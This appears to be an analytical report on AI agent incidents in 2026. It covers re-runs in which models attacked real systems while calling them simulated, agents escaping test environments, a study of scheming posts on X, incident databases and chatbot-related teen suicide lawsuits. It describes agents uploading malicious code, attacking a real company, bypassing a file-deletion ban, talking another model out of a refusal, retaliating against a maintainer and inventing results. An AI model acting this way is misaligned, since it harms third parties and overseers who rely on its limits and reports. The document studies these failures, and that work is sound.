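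Combining the two kinds of rate gives a rough estimate of how often the dangerous situation arose. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the similar name, did something severely harmful in 22% of its runs of the replica. If it behaved the same way in reality, its four harmful runs would mean it faced such a situation in about 18 runs. The true number was probably higher, because the AI model that ran the replica tried to draw out bad behaviour, which makes 22% an overestimate.

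Predicting harm outside tests from these figures requires knowing how often people will put agents into dangerous situations, which Anthropic doesn't know. The figure of 1 in 69 million applies only while agents do the same mix of work. If companies start giving agents long tasks with an open internet connection and little supervision, the share of dangerous situations will rise even if the models don't change.

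Different simulations also give different results. In both Anthropic's replica and AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 did worst of the models tested, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did much better. But Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in 33% of runs of the replica, and tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3% of runs in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5's rate was 2.5 times as high as Mythos 5.1's in the replica and 200 times as high in AISI's scenarios. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 31% in the replica and 1% in AISI's scenarios.

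### How the first explanation failed

When Anthropic announced its three incidents in July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values. (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The company had told the models that they had no internet access, and it thought they had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems for part of the exercise. It said that its newest, unreleased model had stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, while the older Opus 4.7 had carried on. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

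In September Anthropic withdrew most of this. It had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found that their reasoning had been biased towards whatever interpretation of the evidence let them continue, and that they had pursued tasks recklessly.

To test for bias in the PyPI incident, the company showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received, on its own, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly described the system as real in about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise a real system, but did so much less often in the middle of a task that depended on the system being fake.

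Anthropic then did re-runs, changing what the model saw. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of re-runs.

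In re-runs, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems the task allowed. This fell to 40% when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder, and without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue, much as people become reluctant to drop a plan they have spent hours on.

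Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. Adding proof that the company was an established business made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of re-runs in which the model touched the site from 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. In July, the two models had seemed to make the same mistake to different degrees. A remedy based on the PyPI incident, such as making it more obvious that the internet is real, would not have helped with Opus 4.7.

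The newest model's decision to stop was probably the most encouraging detail in the July account, but it rested on one run. Anthropic returned the model to the moment when it recognised a real company and let it take up to 10 more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of re-runs. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't quite prove the original stop was luck, because the model might have stopped a little later. The data don't show how likely that was. If every 10 actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If instead a model that ignores the evidence once keeps ignoring it, it might never have stopped.

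Anthropic stood to benefit from its July explanation, which blamed a configuration rather than its product. In September it replaced that explanation with a less flattering one, which makes the later version more credible. The change also shows that a company can learn little from a week of reading logs, even when the logs record every action.

### Telling the model that its target was real

In August, AISI's staff were also unsure how far Mythos 5 had understood during their incident that it was dealing with real people, and in the autumn they tested this with re-runs. On long tasks, software condenses the record of a model's work into a summary, and the model continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced words such as "persona" that wrongly described the maintainer as simulated. They also added up to 16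 facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They tried nine different numbers of added facts and ran the model 25 times with each.

Even with all 16 facts in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. The true rate could still be as low as 89%, so the facts may have had a small effect that the experiment missed. But when the researchers paused the task and asked the model directly, about four facts were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even after answering correctly, it continued the attack when it returned to the task. A similar gap between answers and actions is likely when people test a model by asking what it would do.

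Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same gap, often attacking in circumstances where they said an attack would cause real harm. The result depends partly on wording, since the gap was clear in only three models when the question was whether the maintainer was real instead of whether the attack would hurt anybody.

When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 31%), less often than with the facts alone. Anthropic's flat statement about the live internet had worked better than AISI's 16 facts, perhaps because of where each appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest text the model read, and AISI put its facts in a summary of earlier work, where the model's tendency to continue what it was doing could override them.

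The AISI researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer's project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers now use. Another was that the clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Wakefield's critics had pointed to the same one-sidedness in his paper. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

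### Re-runs compared with rechallenge

A re-run compares a subject with itself, as does rechallenge, in which a patient takes the suspected drug again. The re-run is the more exact comparison. A patient who has already had a rash is no longer in exactly the same condition, but researchers can return a model to the same moment with the same memory as often as they like and change a single detail each time. Re-runs also harm nobody, because software simulates the replies of every system the model tries to reach.

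The main weakness of re-running an incident is that nothing outside the model is real, whereas a drug rechallenge uses the real drug. A model that calls its surroundings simulated is therefore correct. In Anthropic's replica, whenever Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had written that at least some part of the situation was fake. That inference was bad in the PyPI incident but may have been good in the replica, and the 82% rate doesn't distinguish good inferences from bad ones.

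A model that notices it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would in reality because its targets seem fake, or behave better because it suspects a test of its values. In 89% of runs of AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra described its tools' results as invented, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the original incident. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its values in only 2% of runs, but Anthropic's newer models did so far more often. Their low attack rates could mean that their values have improved or that they are better at spotting the test. Rechallenge has the same problem when patients know which dose contains the drug. Doctors solve it with a placebo, but nobody has yet built a simulation that a capable model reliably takes for the real world.

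A model can have a low attack rate for reasons other than believing attacks are wrong. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's scenarios, but the reason it wrote down was usually that the attack was impractical, and seldom that it was wrong. A more skilled model with the same attitude might have gone ahead.

Re-runs that begin partway through a recorded task are also limited because the model inherits everything it did before that point, including its harmful acts, and may continue them to stay consistent. Such a re-run can show how hard the model is to stop once it has started, but not how often it would start. When researchers put a newer model into an older model's recorded situation, the newer model also inherits actions it might never have taken. Anthropic built its replica partly to avoid this, by starting each run from the beginning.

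Both groups also used AI models to judge the results. AISI used Opus 5 to simulate the outside world and to classify what the models did, although Opus 5 was one of the models under test. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions of a situation more than absolute rates, because a biased judge is usually biased the same way in both versions. For the same reason, the finding that 16 facts made no difference to Mythos 5 is more reliable than the figures of 60% or 82%.

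AISI's researchers recommend treating harmful conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. Their best reason is that models in these incidents wrongly said this about real systems. OpenAI has also reported such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from ordinary work. This evidence supports taking the behaviour seriously, but it doesn't show that its frequency in a simulation predicts its frequency elsewhere.

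### Bad test environments or bad models

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Thallam (2026) argues that the test environments were faulty and that the models had not outsmarted the people in charge of them. Thallam says cybersecurity standards that have existed for years would have prevented the failures, and proposes a law on reporting incidents rather than a change in the models.

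Much evidence supports this view. The same firm built the environments for all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a configuration error left each one open to the internet. In none of them was the model told which systems it was allowed to attack. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times. When Anthropic re-ran the research model's incident with a working way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and it conceded that its choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. In *Incident Report*, a note on AISI's findings, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calls the result "entirely unsurprising" given that set-up.

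OpenAI's case fits less well, because its agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. But an outsider could still argue that, as a matter of ordinary security practice, the company should have stopped the tests after the compromise of 5 July.

Anthropic replies that the configuration error was the immediate cause but exposed a second failure, in the model. The strongest support for this is that Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of runs in the replica, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 12%. The environment was the same for both models, so it can't be the whole explanation.

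The two explanations are compatible. The harm required both an open connection and a model that would attack strangers, so it makes no sense to divide the blame between them by percentage. Investigators of the Tempe crash named both a distracted operator and a company that had switched off the car's emergency braking. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly argues that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that the model's conduct still needs explaining because people are giving such models long, unsupervised tasks.

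The two causes are also linked through training. According to Axios, OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes received rewards in training after using methods its staff never intended, which can teach a model to use them again. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face had trained while the message board was already there. Anthropic tested the idea with a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its eight ordinary models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs. A model trained in a badly built environment can therefore go on to behave badly in environments without flaws.

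Anthropic also made a training choice that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It trained two versions, one of which practised on tasks with no legitimate solution, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because its employees found it more usable and the company suspected that the practice made the model lazy. It now calls this choice a mistake. However, the company found no single cause of the biased reasoning, and a model trained on more of these tasks still showed some of it.

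In practice, the disagreement is about who is at risk outside tests. If the test environments were the main problem, repairing them would remove most of the danger. Anthropic thinks the misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to hack anything, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the three main incidents. But Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59% of simulated tasks involving ordinary software work. For such work, Anthropic offers a safeguard that checks each action before an agent takes it. In the recorded incidents, this safeguard would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's attack looked so much like a normal exercise.

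## AI incident databases: what counting reports can show

Anthropic looked for break-ins by searching 481 million of its own transcripts. Outsiders don't have such records, so to learn how often AI systems do harm, they usually have to start from public collections of reported incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, launched in 2023 by the OECD, a group of 38 mostly high-income countries. Their totals keep rising, but that doesn't necessarily mean the danger is rising too.

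### Human editors and automatic sorting

People submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and human editors decide which to admit. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). It had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors pass on articles they happen to read rather than search for incidents, so the collection depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

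*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' rules. An editor asks whether there was a specific event involving an identifiable AI system, whether that system helped cause real harm or a near miss, and whether at least one source supports the account. To judge causation, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The harm can be modest, such as an unjustified account suspension. A near miss counts if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a customer from paying a scammer who used a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually doesn't count. Editors normally leave out errors confined to a test. They record allegations without ruling on whether each one is true.

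The OECD uses software to sort news reports for its AI incident monitor. A commercial service groups articles that seem to be about the same event, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the others can become a second entry for the same event. The monitor also includes general articles about trends.

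These choices greatly affect the totals. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 600 entries in the OECD monitor that concerned workers in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024, and 57 labour-related incidents in the whole AIID, which covers all countries and years. Ledford picked out the 57 by hand after a keyword search, while the OECD's software tagged the 600 automatically and marked 35% of them as future threats.

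Even within one database, entries don't each represent the same number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among American users. They found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. In the AIID they found 12 entries, which a language model judged to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two entries accounted for nearly all of these, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

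### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an event must pass before it reaches an AI incident database. If an AI agent at a small company deletes a folder of customer records overnight, someone has to notice that the records are gone (detection) and work out that the agent deleted them, rather than a colleague or a failing disk (attribution). The company has to keep the log or write the event down (recording). Someone has to tell the public, although the company may prefer silence and may forbid its staff to speak (disclosure). A journalist or a contributor has to pick the story up (capture). Finally, the database's editors or software have to classify the event as an incident under the database's definition, which they may not do if the company restored everything from a backup the next morning (scope).

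The table uses made-up pass rates to show how the losses multiply.

| Filter | Robotaxi injures a pedestrian | Agent deletes a user's files | Credit-scoring model wrongly refuses a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| Attribution | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Recording | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Disclosure | 90% | 5% | 10% |
| Capture | 70% | 5% | 20% |
| Scope | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Entries per 10,000 events | 5,985 | 11 | 2 |

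No single filter removes an extreme share of the wrongful loan refusals, but together they leave only one in 5,000 with an entry. At these assumed rates, refusals would have to be about 3,000 times as common as robotaxi injuries to appear equally often. The real pass rates are unknown, but Mengesha and colleagues expect them to differ in the same direction. They think databases are likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims who speak up, and unlikely to record slow harms spread over many people, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country.

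### Collecting evidence of scheming from posts on X

Databases that rely on the news are especially likely to miss misbehaviour by AI agents, which is often technical and injures nobody. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London funded by the UK government's AISI, used posts on the social network X instead. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers did not intend. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, in which a system acted against its user's wishes or concealed something, but did not necessarily do both.

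The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, reduced these to 183,420. These are posts that the model flagged as possibly relevant, although the paper's summary calls them transcripts, and most contained no good evidence of scheming.

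Claude Opus 4.6 then read each post with its images and scored the strength of the evidence from 0 to 9. It was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error unless the evidence suggested otherwise. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored 5, the level for evidence that is clear but partial, minor or slightly suspect. One scored 8 and none scored 9.

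To check the scoring, two researchers rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. That is good agreement, but the sample is far too small to check scoring that accepted only about one post in 205. If Claude wrongly accepted just one irrelevant post in 400, about 460 of the 895 accepted posts would be false alarms. Even a perfect result on 52 posts would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, by the rule of three.

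The researchers also merged duplicate posts imperfectly. They correctly counted one agent's mass deletion of a user's emails as a single incident, though it accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. But they counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although their own notes describe two of them as later reports of events already on the list.

The study is most convincing on single cases. In the case that scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh described the episode himself, and the agent's owner later released its standing instructions, which did not tell it to behave this way. This evidence is enough to show that an agent in ordinary use can retaliate against a person who blocks its task. In other cases, a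 coding agent got around a ban on deleting files by using another method, and after Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video, Claude Code persuaded it by presenting the job as help for people with hearing impairments.

### Why the count rose fivefold

In the most quoted result, Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so the share of those posts with credible evidence almost tripled, from 0.21% to 0.60%. Statistical tests found that the chance of random variation producing such a rise in the daily count was far below one in a billion, but the tests don't show whether the models changed.

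The comparison accounts reasonably well for growth in the number of users, because twice as many people using the same products in the same way would have doubled both counts. It also makes a constant rate of false alarms an unlikely explanation. If Claude had wrongly accepted one post in 1,000 throughout, false alarms would have risen only from 31 to 53, and genuine cases would have risen even more steeply, from 34 to 266.

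The screened posts are a poor measure of growth in the use of agents, because more than 99% of them scored below 5 and people can write such posts about any chatbot, whereas deleting a drive or taking over another account requires an agent with access to a computer. Several new agent products came out during these five months, including OpenClaw, which was involved in many of the incidents. The incident count equals the number of agent runs, times the share that go wrong, times the share of those that somebody posts with evidence. If agent runs had grown 2.5-fold and people had become twice as likely to post a screenshot, the count would have risen fivefold with no change in the models' behaviour.

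The 1.7-fold figure also corrects for only part of the growth in attention. It measures how much more people talked about the subject, but not whether they had become better at documenting it. Someone who reads about an agent deleting a stranger's emails may look again at files that went missing last month and post the log. Stimulated reporting of this kind followed the MMR scare and the withdrawal of Vioxx.

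Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use of agents or changed reporting could explain the increase, and that they have no figure for total agent use. Anthropic and OpenAI have that figure for their own models, and either could divide the number of unauthorised deletions by the number of agent sessions for each one. A rise in that rate would be much harder to attribute to wider use or changed reporting.

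News outlets reported the study in late March 2026, and the OECD monitor then logged it as an AI incident. The entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*, collects 15 articles, seven of them in Greek. The software labelled 14 as reports of an incident and one as a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm had been reported. The monitor turned nearly 700 events into one entry, and any that had already made the news may also have its own entry. Under the AIID's rules, an aggregate study that doesn't identify individual events belongs in a separate category for general concerns.

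### Anecdotes about apes and AI

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a broader case against this kind of evidence by comparing research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test, and that researchers on scheming risk doing the same.

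The best-known ape anecdote concerns Washoe, a chimpanzee who made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have noticed some water and then a bird. An animal that makes thousands of signs will produce some apt pairs by luck, and those are the ones people remember. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed the films and found that Nim had often copied signs his teachers had just made.

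Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept much of the criticism of laboratory tests for scheming, including that some experiments produced anecdotes instead of testing a hypothesis and that some encouraged the bad behaviour they found. They respond by collecting cases from ordinary use, where no experimenter is trying to provoke anything. These cases answer the complaint that the behaviour exists only in contrived tests, as do the break-ins of 2026, which reached real companies.

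The study doesn't answer the complaint about selection, which is a bigger problem on X than in a laboratory. An experimenter usually knows how many runs there were, but nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported for each post. The study's interpretation of motives is also weak. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 told a user twice that it had saved some files when it had not. The study lists this as strategic deception, but it could equally be a mistake about what the program had done. In another, an agent invented results and later said it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". A language model will produce a plausible reason for almost anything when asked, so its explanation is little evidence of why it invented the results.

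Re-runs such as AISI's with Mythos 5 address the limits of anecdotes better than counting reports does. AISI started from a single case and tested a hypothesis over a known number of runs.

### How drug safety compares reports with each other

Regulators who collect reports of drug reactions also lack a denominator. One way round this is the reporting odds ratio, which compares reports with other reports instead of with patients. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, divided like this:

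| | Liver injury | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 480 |
| All other drugs | 995 | 98,505 |

The odds that a report about drug X concerns the liver are 20 ÷ 480, or 0.042. For all other drugs they are 995 ÷ 98,505, or 0.010. The reporting odds ratio is one divided by the other, about 4.1. For a 95% interval, analysts take the natural logarithm of the ratio and add and subtract

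1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/480 + 1/995 + 1/98,505) ≈ 0.45

Converting back gives a range of 2.6 to 6.5. Analysts commonly treat a result as a signal if the lower limit is above 1 and there are at least three reports.

The ratio does not depend on how widely a drug is used or how much general publicity it gets. If sales of drug X tripled, or doctors became three times as likely to report any reaction to it, both numbers in the top row would triple and the ratio would stay at 4.1.

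Publicity about one harm can raise its ratio. If newspapers linked drug X to liver damage and reports of that harm tripled, the ratio would rise to 12.4. The ratio can also rise because a drug has improved. If a new formulation halved the other reactions, from 480 reports to 240, the ratio would double to about 8.3 without any increase in liver damage. A high ratio is therefore only a reason to investigate, and researchers often don't, as the 56 unconfirmed signals in the 2024 survey by Loke and his colleagues showed.

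### Trying the method on AI incidents

The largest study of AI incidents involving children is detailed enough to test what counting reports can show. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 such incidents, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. They assigned each incident a main cause and, where the reports allowed, a kind of harm to the child. In 146 incidents, they judged the main cause to be a product that encouraged users to rely on it too much or to treat it as a person. Of those incidents, 49 involved psychological harm, out of 409 such cases in the whole collection.

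Psychological harm accounts for 34% of the incidents attributed to products that imitate friendship (49 cases) and 30% of all other incidents (360 of 1,185). The reporting odds ratio is 1.2, with a range of 0.8 to 1.7, so the data show no clear link between these products and psychological harm.

The labels may be hiding an association. Jiao and colleagues classified the suicide of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a companion chatbot as physical harm, because they coded cases by outcome. Their coders also agreed only moderately about causes, and random errors in classifying causes push the ratio towards 1. Anyone applying the method to AI needs categories that keep together the cases they want to compare.

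AI incident databases would also need far more reports to use this method. If the AIID's 1,460 incidents were spread evenly over 30 products and 20 kinds of harm, each combination would have between two and three. The World Health Organization's VigiBase holds tens of millions of reports. The method also depends on routine reports, because the "any other reaction" column has to reflect a product's everyday problems. A database of news stories contains mostly dramatic incidents, so it offers a poor comparison.

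Each entry would have to name the product and its version, because companies often change a model while keeping its name. Entries from 2022 about a chatbot may be of little use in assessing the chatbot that has the same name in 2026.

Finding the cause of an incident takes even more detail. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need logs of what an agent did, documents on how its developers built it, and information about the tools it used. Companies consider this information sensitive, so public databases usually lack it. Without it, a reader can learn from an entry that an agent deleted some files, but not whether the user's instruction was ambiguous, the tool was faulty or the agent ignored an order.

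Insurers might be able to supply some of the missing data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared database that would combine public incidents with insurers' private data on their customers. It also proposes a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme like the one NASA runs for aviation, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so the proposal serves its business. Still, an insurer that sets its prices by how much a customer uses agents would have data on both claims and use, which no public database has.

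### Findings that survive missing reports

Despite these faults, the databases are good at showing what kinds of failure exist. Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 of their 1,331 incidents to how people deployed, governed or designed a product and only 196 to technical faults in a model. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used a "nudification" app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The app worked as intended and the girls had never used it, so testing the model's accuracy or its behaviour towards its users would not have revealed the danger. The exact split between causes depends on what newspapers cover, and Jiao and colleagues warn that their figures show how common a harm is among reported incidents, not among children.

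Repeated cases can also point to a fault worth fixing. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found six people who reported losing data to Claude between late December 2025 and early March 2026. One lost recorded calls when the agent tested a delete function on them, and another lost a downloads folder because the agent hadn't checked where some links led. Six cases don't show how often this happens, but a developer doesn't need to know that to decide that an agent should ask before it deletes anything.

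Incident collections can also reveal what companies leave out of their own accounts. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared them with the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which must describe risks that matter to investors. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, and in half of those cases it had never named that type of risk. The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the kind of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

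This use of the data is sound because one documented incident is enough to show that a risk was real, even if many others went unreported. The figure of one half is less reliable, since a different mix of news stories would change it. A gap in a filing also isn't necessarily illegal, because an incident can harm the public without costing investors anything. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in these filings, so a database that relied on company reports would be almost empty.

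### Rates, rankings and trends

The counts are a poor basis for ranking companies. Five firms (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, but they also have huge numbers of users and attract a lot of press. If one company had 100 incidents among a billion users and another had 20 among 20 million, the second would have ten times the rate. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against treating the AIID's counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of use. A ranking would also penalise companies that look for their own incidents and report them. Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that had never looked would have a lower count.

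Trends in incident counts have the same weakness. The AIID held 721 incidents in August 2024 and about twice as many two years later, but chatbot use grew enormously over the same period. Mengesha and colleagues tried to allow for this growth in their study of self-harm. They estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of them, respectively. By these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by about two thirds, while their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

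That is the right calculation to attempt, and it shows how incidents can increase even as a product becomes safer. But the fall in the share comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every chatbot on the market. They also assumed that a constant 0.15% of users raised the subject each week. Their simulation gave only a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% chance that the data were too uncertain to classify. The incident databases contributed little beyond a minimum number of cases.

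## Teenagers' deaths and laws on chatbots

Two teenagers' deaths have probably shaped American law on chatbots more than all the thousands of entries in AI incident databases. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personalities. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after seven months of using ChatGPT. Both families sued, and their lawyers published parts of the conversations.

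### What the families allege and the companies answer

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that he died as a result of long, deeply intimate conversations with the company's chatbots, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Character.AI denied responsibility and argued that the constitutional right to free speech covers what its chatbots write. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. The parties later settled, so no jury will decide whether the chatbots contributed to his death. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026.

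Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), they allege that their son first used ChatGPT for help with homework and that it became his closest confidant. They say it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and continued the conversation after he described attempts. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they want damages and a court order requiring age checks, parental controls and the automatic ending of conversations about suicide methods.

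OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Its lawyers told the court that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that the family had quoted selectively from his chats and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

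The Raine case is now part of a joint proceeding in San Francisco, and the families still do not know whether a court can hold OpenAI legally responsible. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12 lawsuits in June, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 by 1 December. The number of lawsuits nearly tripled in six months, but like the surge of reports after Merck withdrew Vioxx, this increase doesn't measure a change in the danger.

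### What a full chat log adds

A doctor writing a case report usually depends on what the patient remembers about the exposure, but Raine's parents had every message, with its date. Their lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT and often used it past two in the morning. The family alleges that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

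The log also makes it possible to compare the two sides' accounts, and both may be accurate. Even if each of 100 referrals to outside help had answered a different flagged message, about 270 flagged messages would have received no referral. Identifying those messages requires the whole transcript. Excerpts are a poor substitute, whichever side chooses them, because they can leave out important facts. It took a regulator with access to medical records to show what Wakefield had left out of his paper on the MMR vaccine.

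Timing is harder to interpret. The Raines allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's instructions on suicide on 12 February 2025, and that their son's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. Messages that software flagged as dangerous rose from two or three a week in December to over 20. Both figures grew roughly tenfold, so flagged messages stayed at around 1% of the total. Either the new instructions or a worsening illness that made him turn to ChatGPT more often could have produced this pattern. OpenAI could separate these explanations better than any court by checking whether flagged messages became more common among all its users after 12 February.

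Some counts from chat logs show little. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias also died, says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that two words from Greek ethics, "eudaimonia" and its translation "flourishing", appeared 32 times in three sessions. The count shows what the conversations were about, but not who kept raising the subject or how it affected Mathias.

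The missed warnings are the most useful part of the Raine log. His family says that the last image he uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk, although his earlier messages had made its meaning plain. If so, the software scored the image without using the months of conversation before it. Uber's test car in Tempe had a comparable fault, since its software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Engineers can repair such a fault without knowing how many people it has harmed. Setzer's last messages are less clear evidence because they were ambiguous and are easy to understand only in hindsight, though his mother's lawyers say he had written openly about suicide before.

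No one can tell from any log what Raine would have done without ChatGPT. OpenAI points to his earlier suicidal thoughts, and his parents' complaint quotes a message in which he said they began when he was about 11. But such thoughts are common among teenagers, and deaths are rare. In a 2023 CDC survey, about 20% of American high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Americans aged 15 to 19 die by suicide at a rate of roughly 10 per 100,000 a year. Even if all of those deaths were among the 20%, that group's risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. Raine's risk was higher if he had already made attempts, as his parents allege, but his history alone does not explain why he died that spring.

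His use of a chatbot does not explain it either. At the same rate, more than 2,000 people in that age group die each year. One survey found that 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. If chatbots had no effect on these deaths, about 72% of those who died, or about 1,500 a year, would still have used them that way.

Re-runs like those in *DelusionEval* could show whether other models would have given Raine a safer reply, which matters for deciding fault, but not what he would have done after reading it.

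### From two cases to new laws

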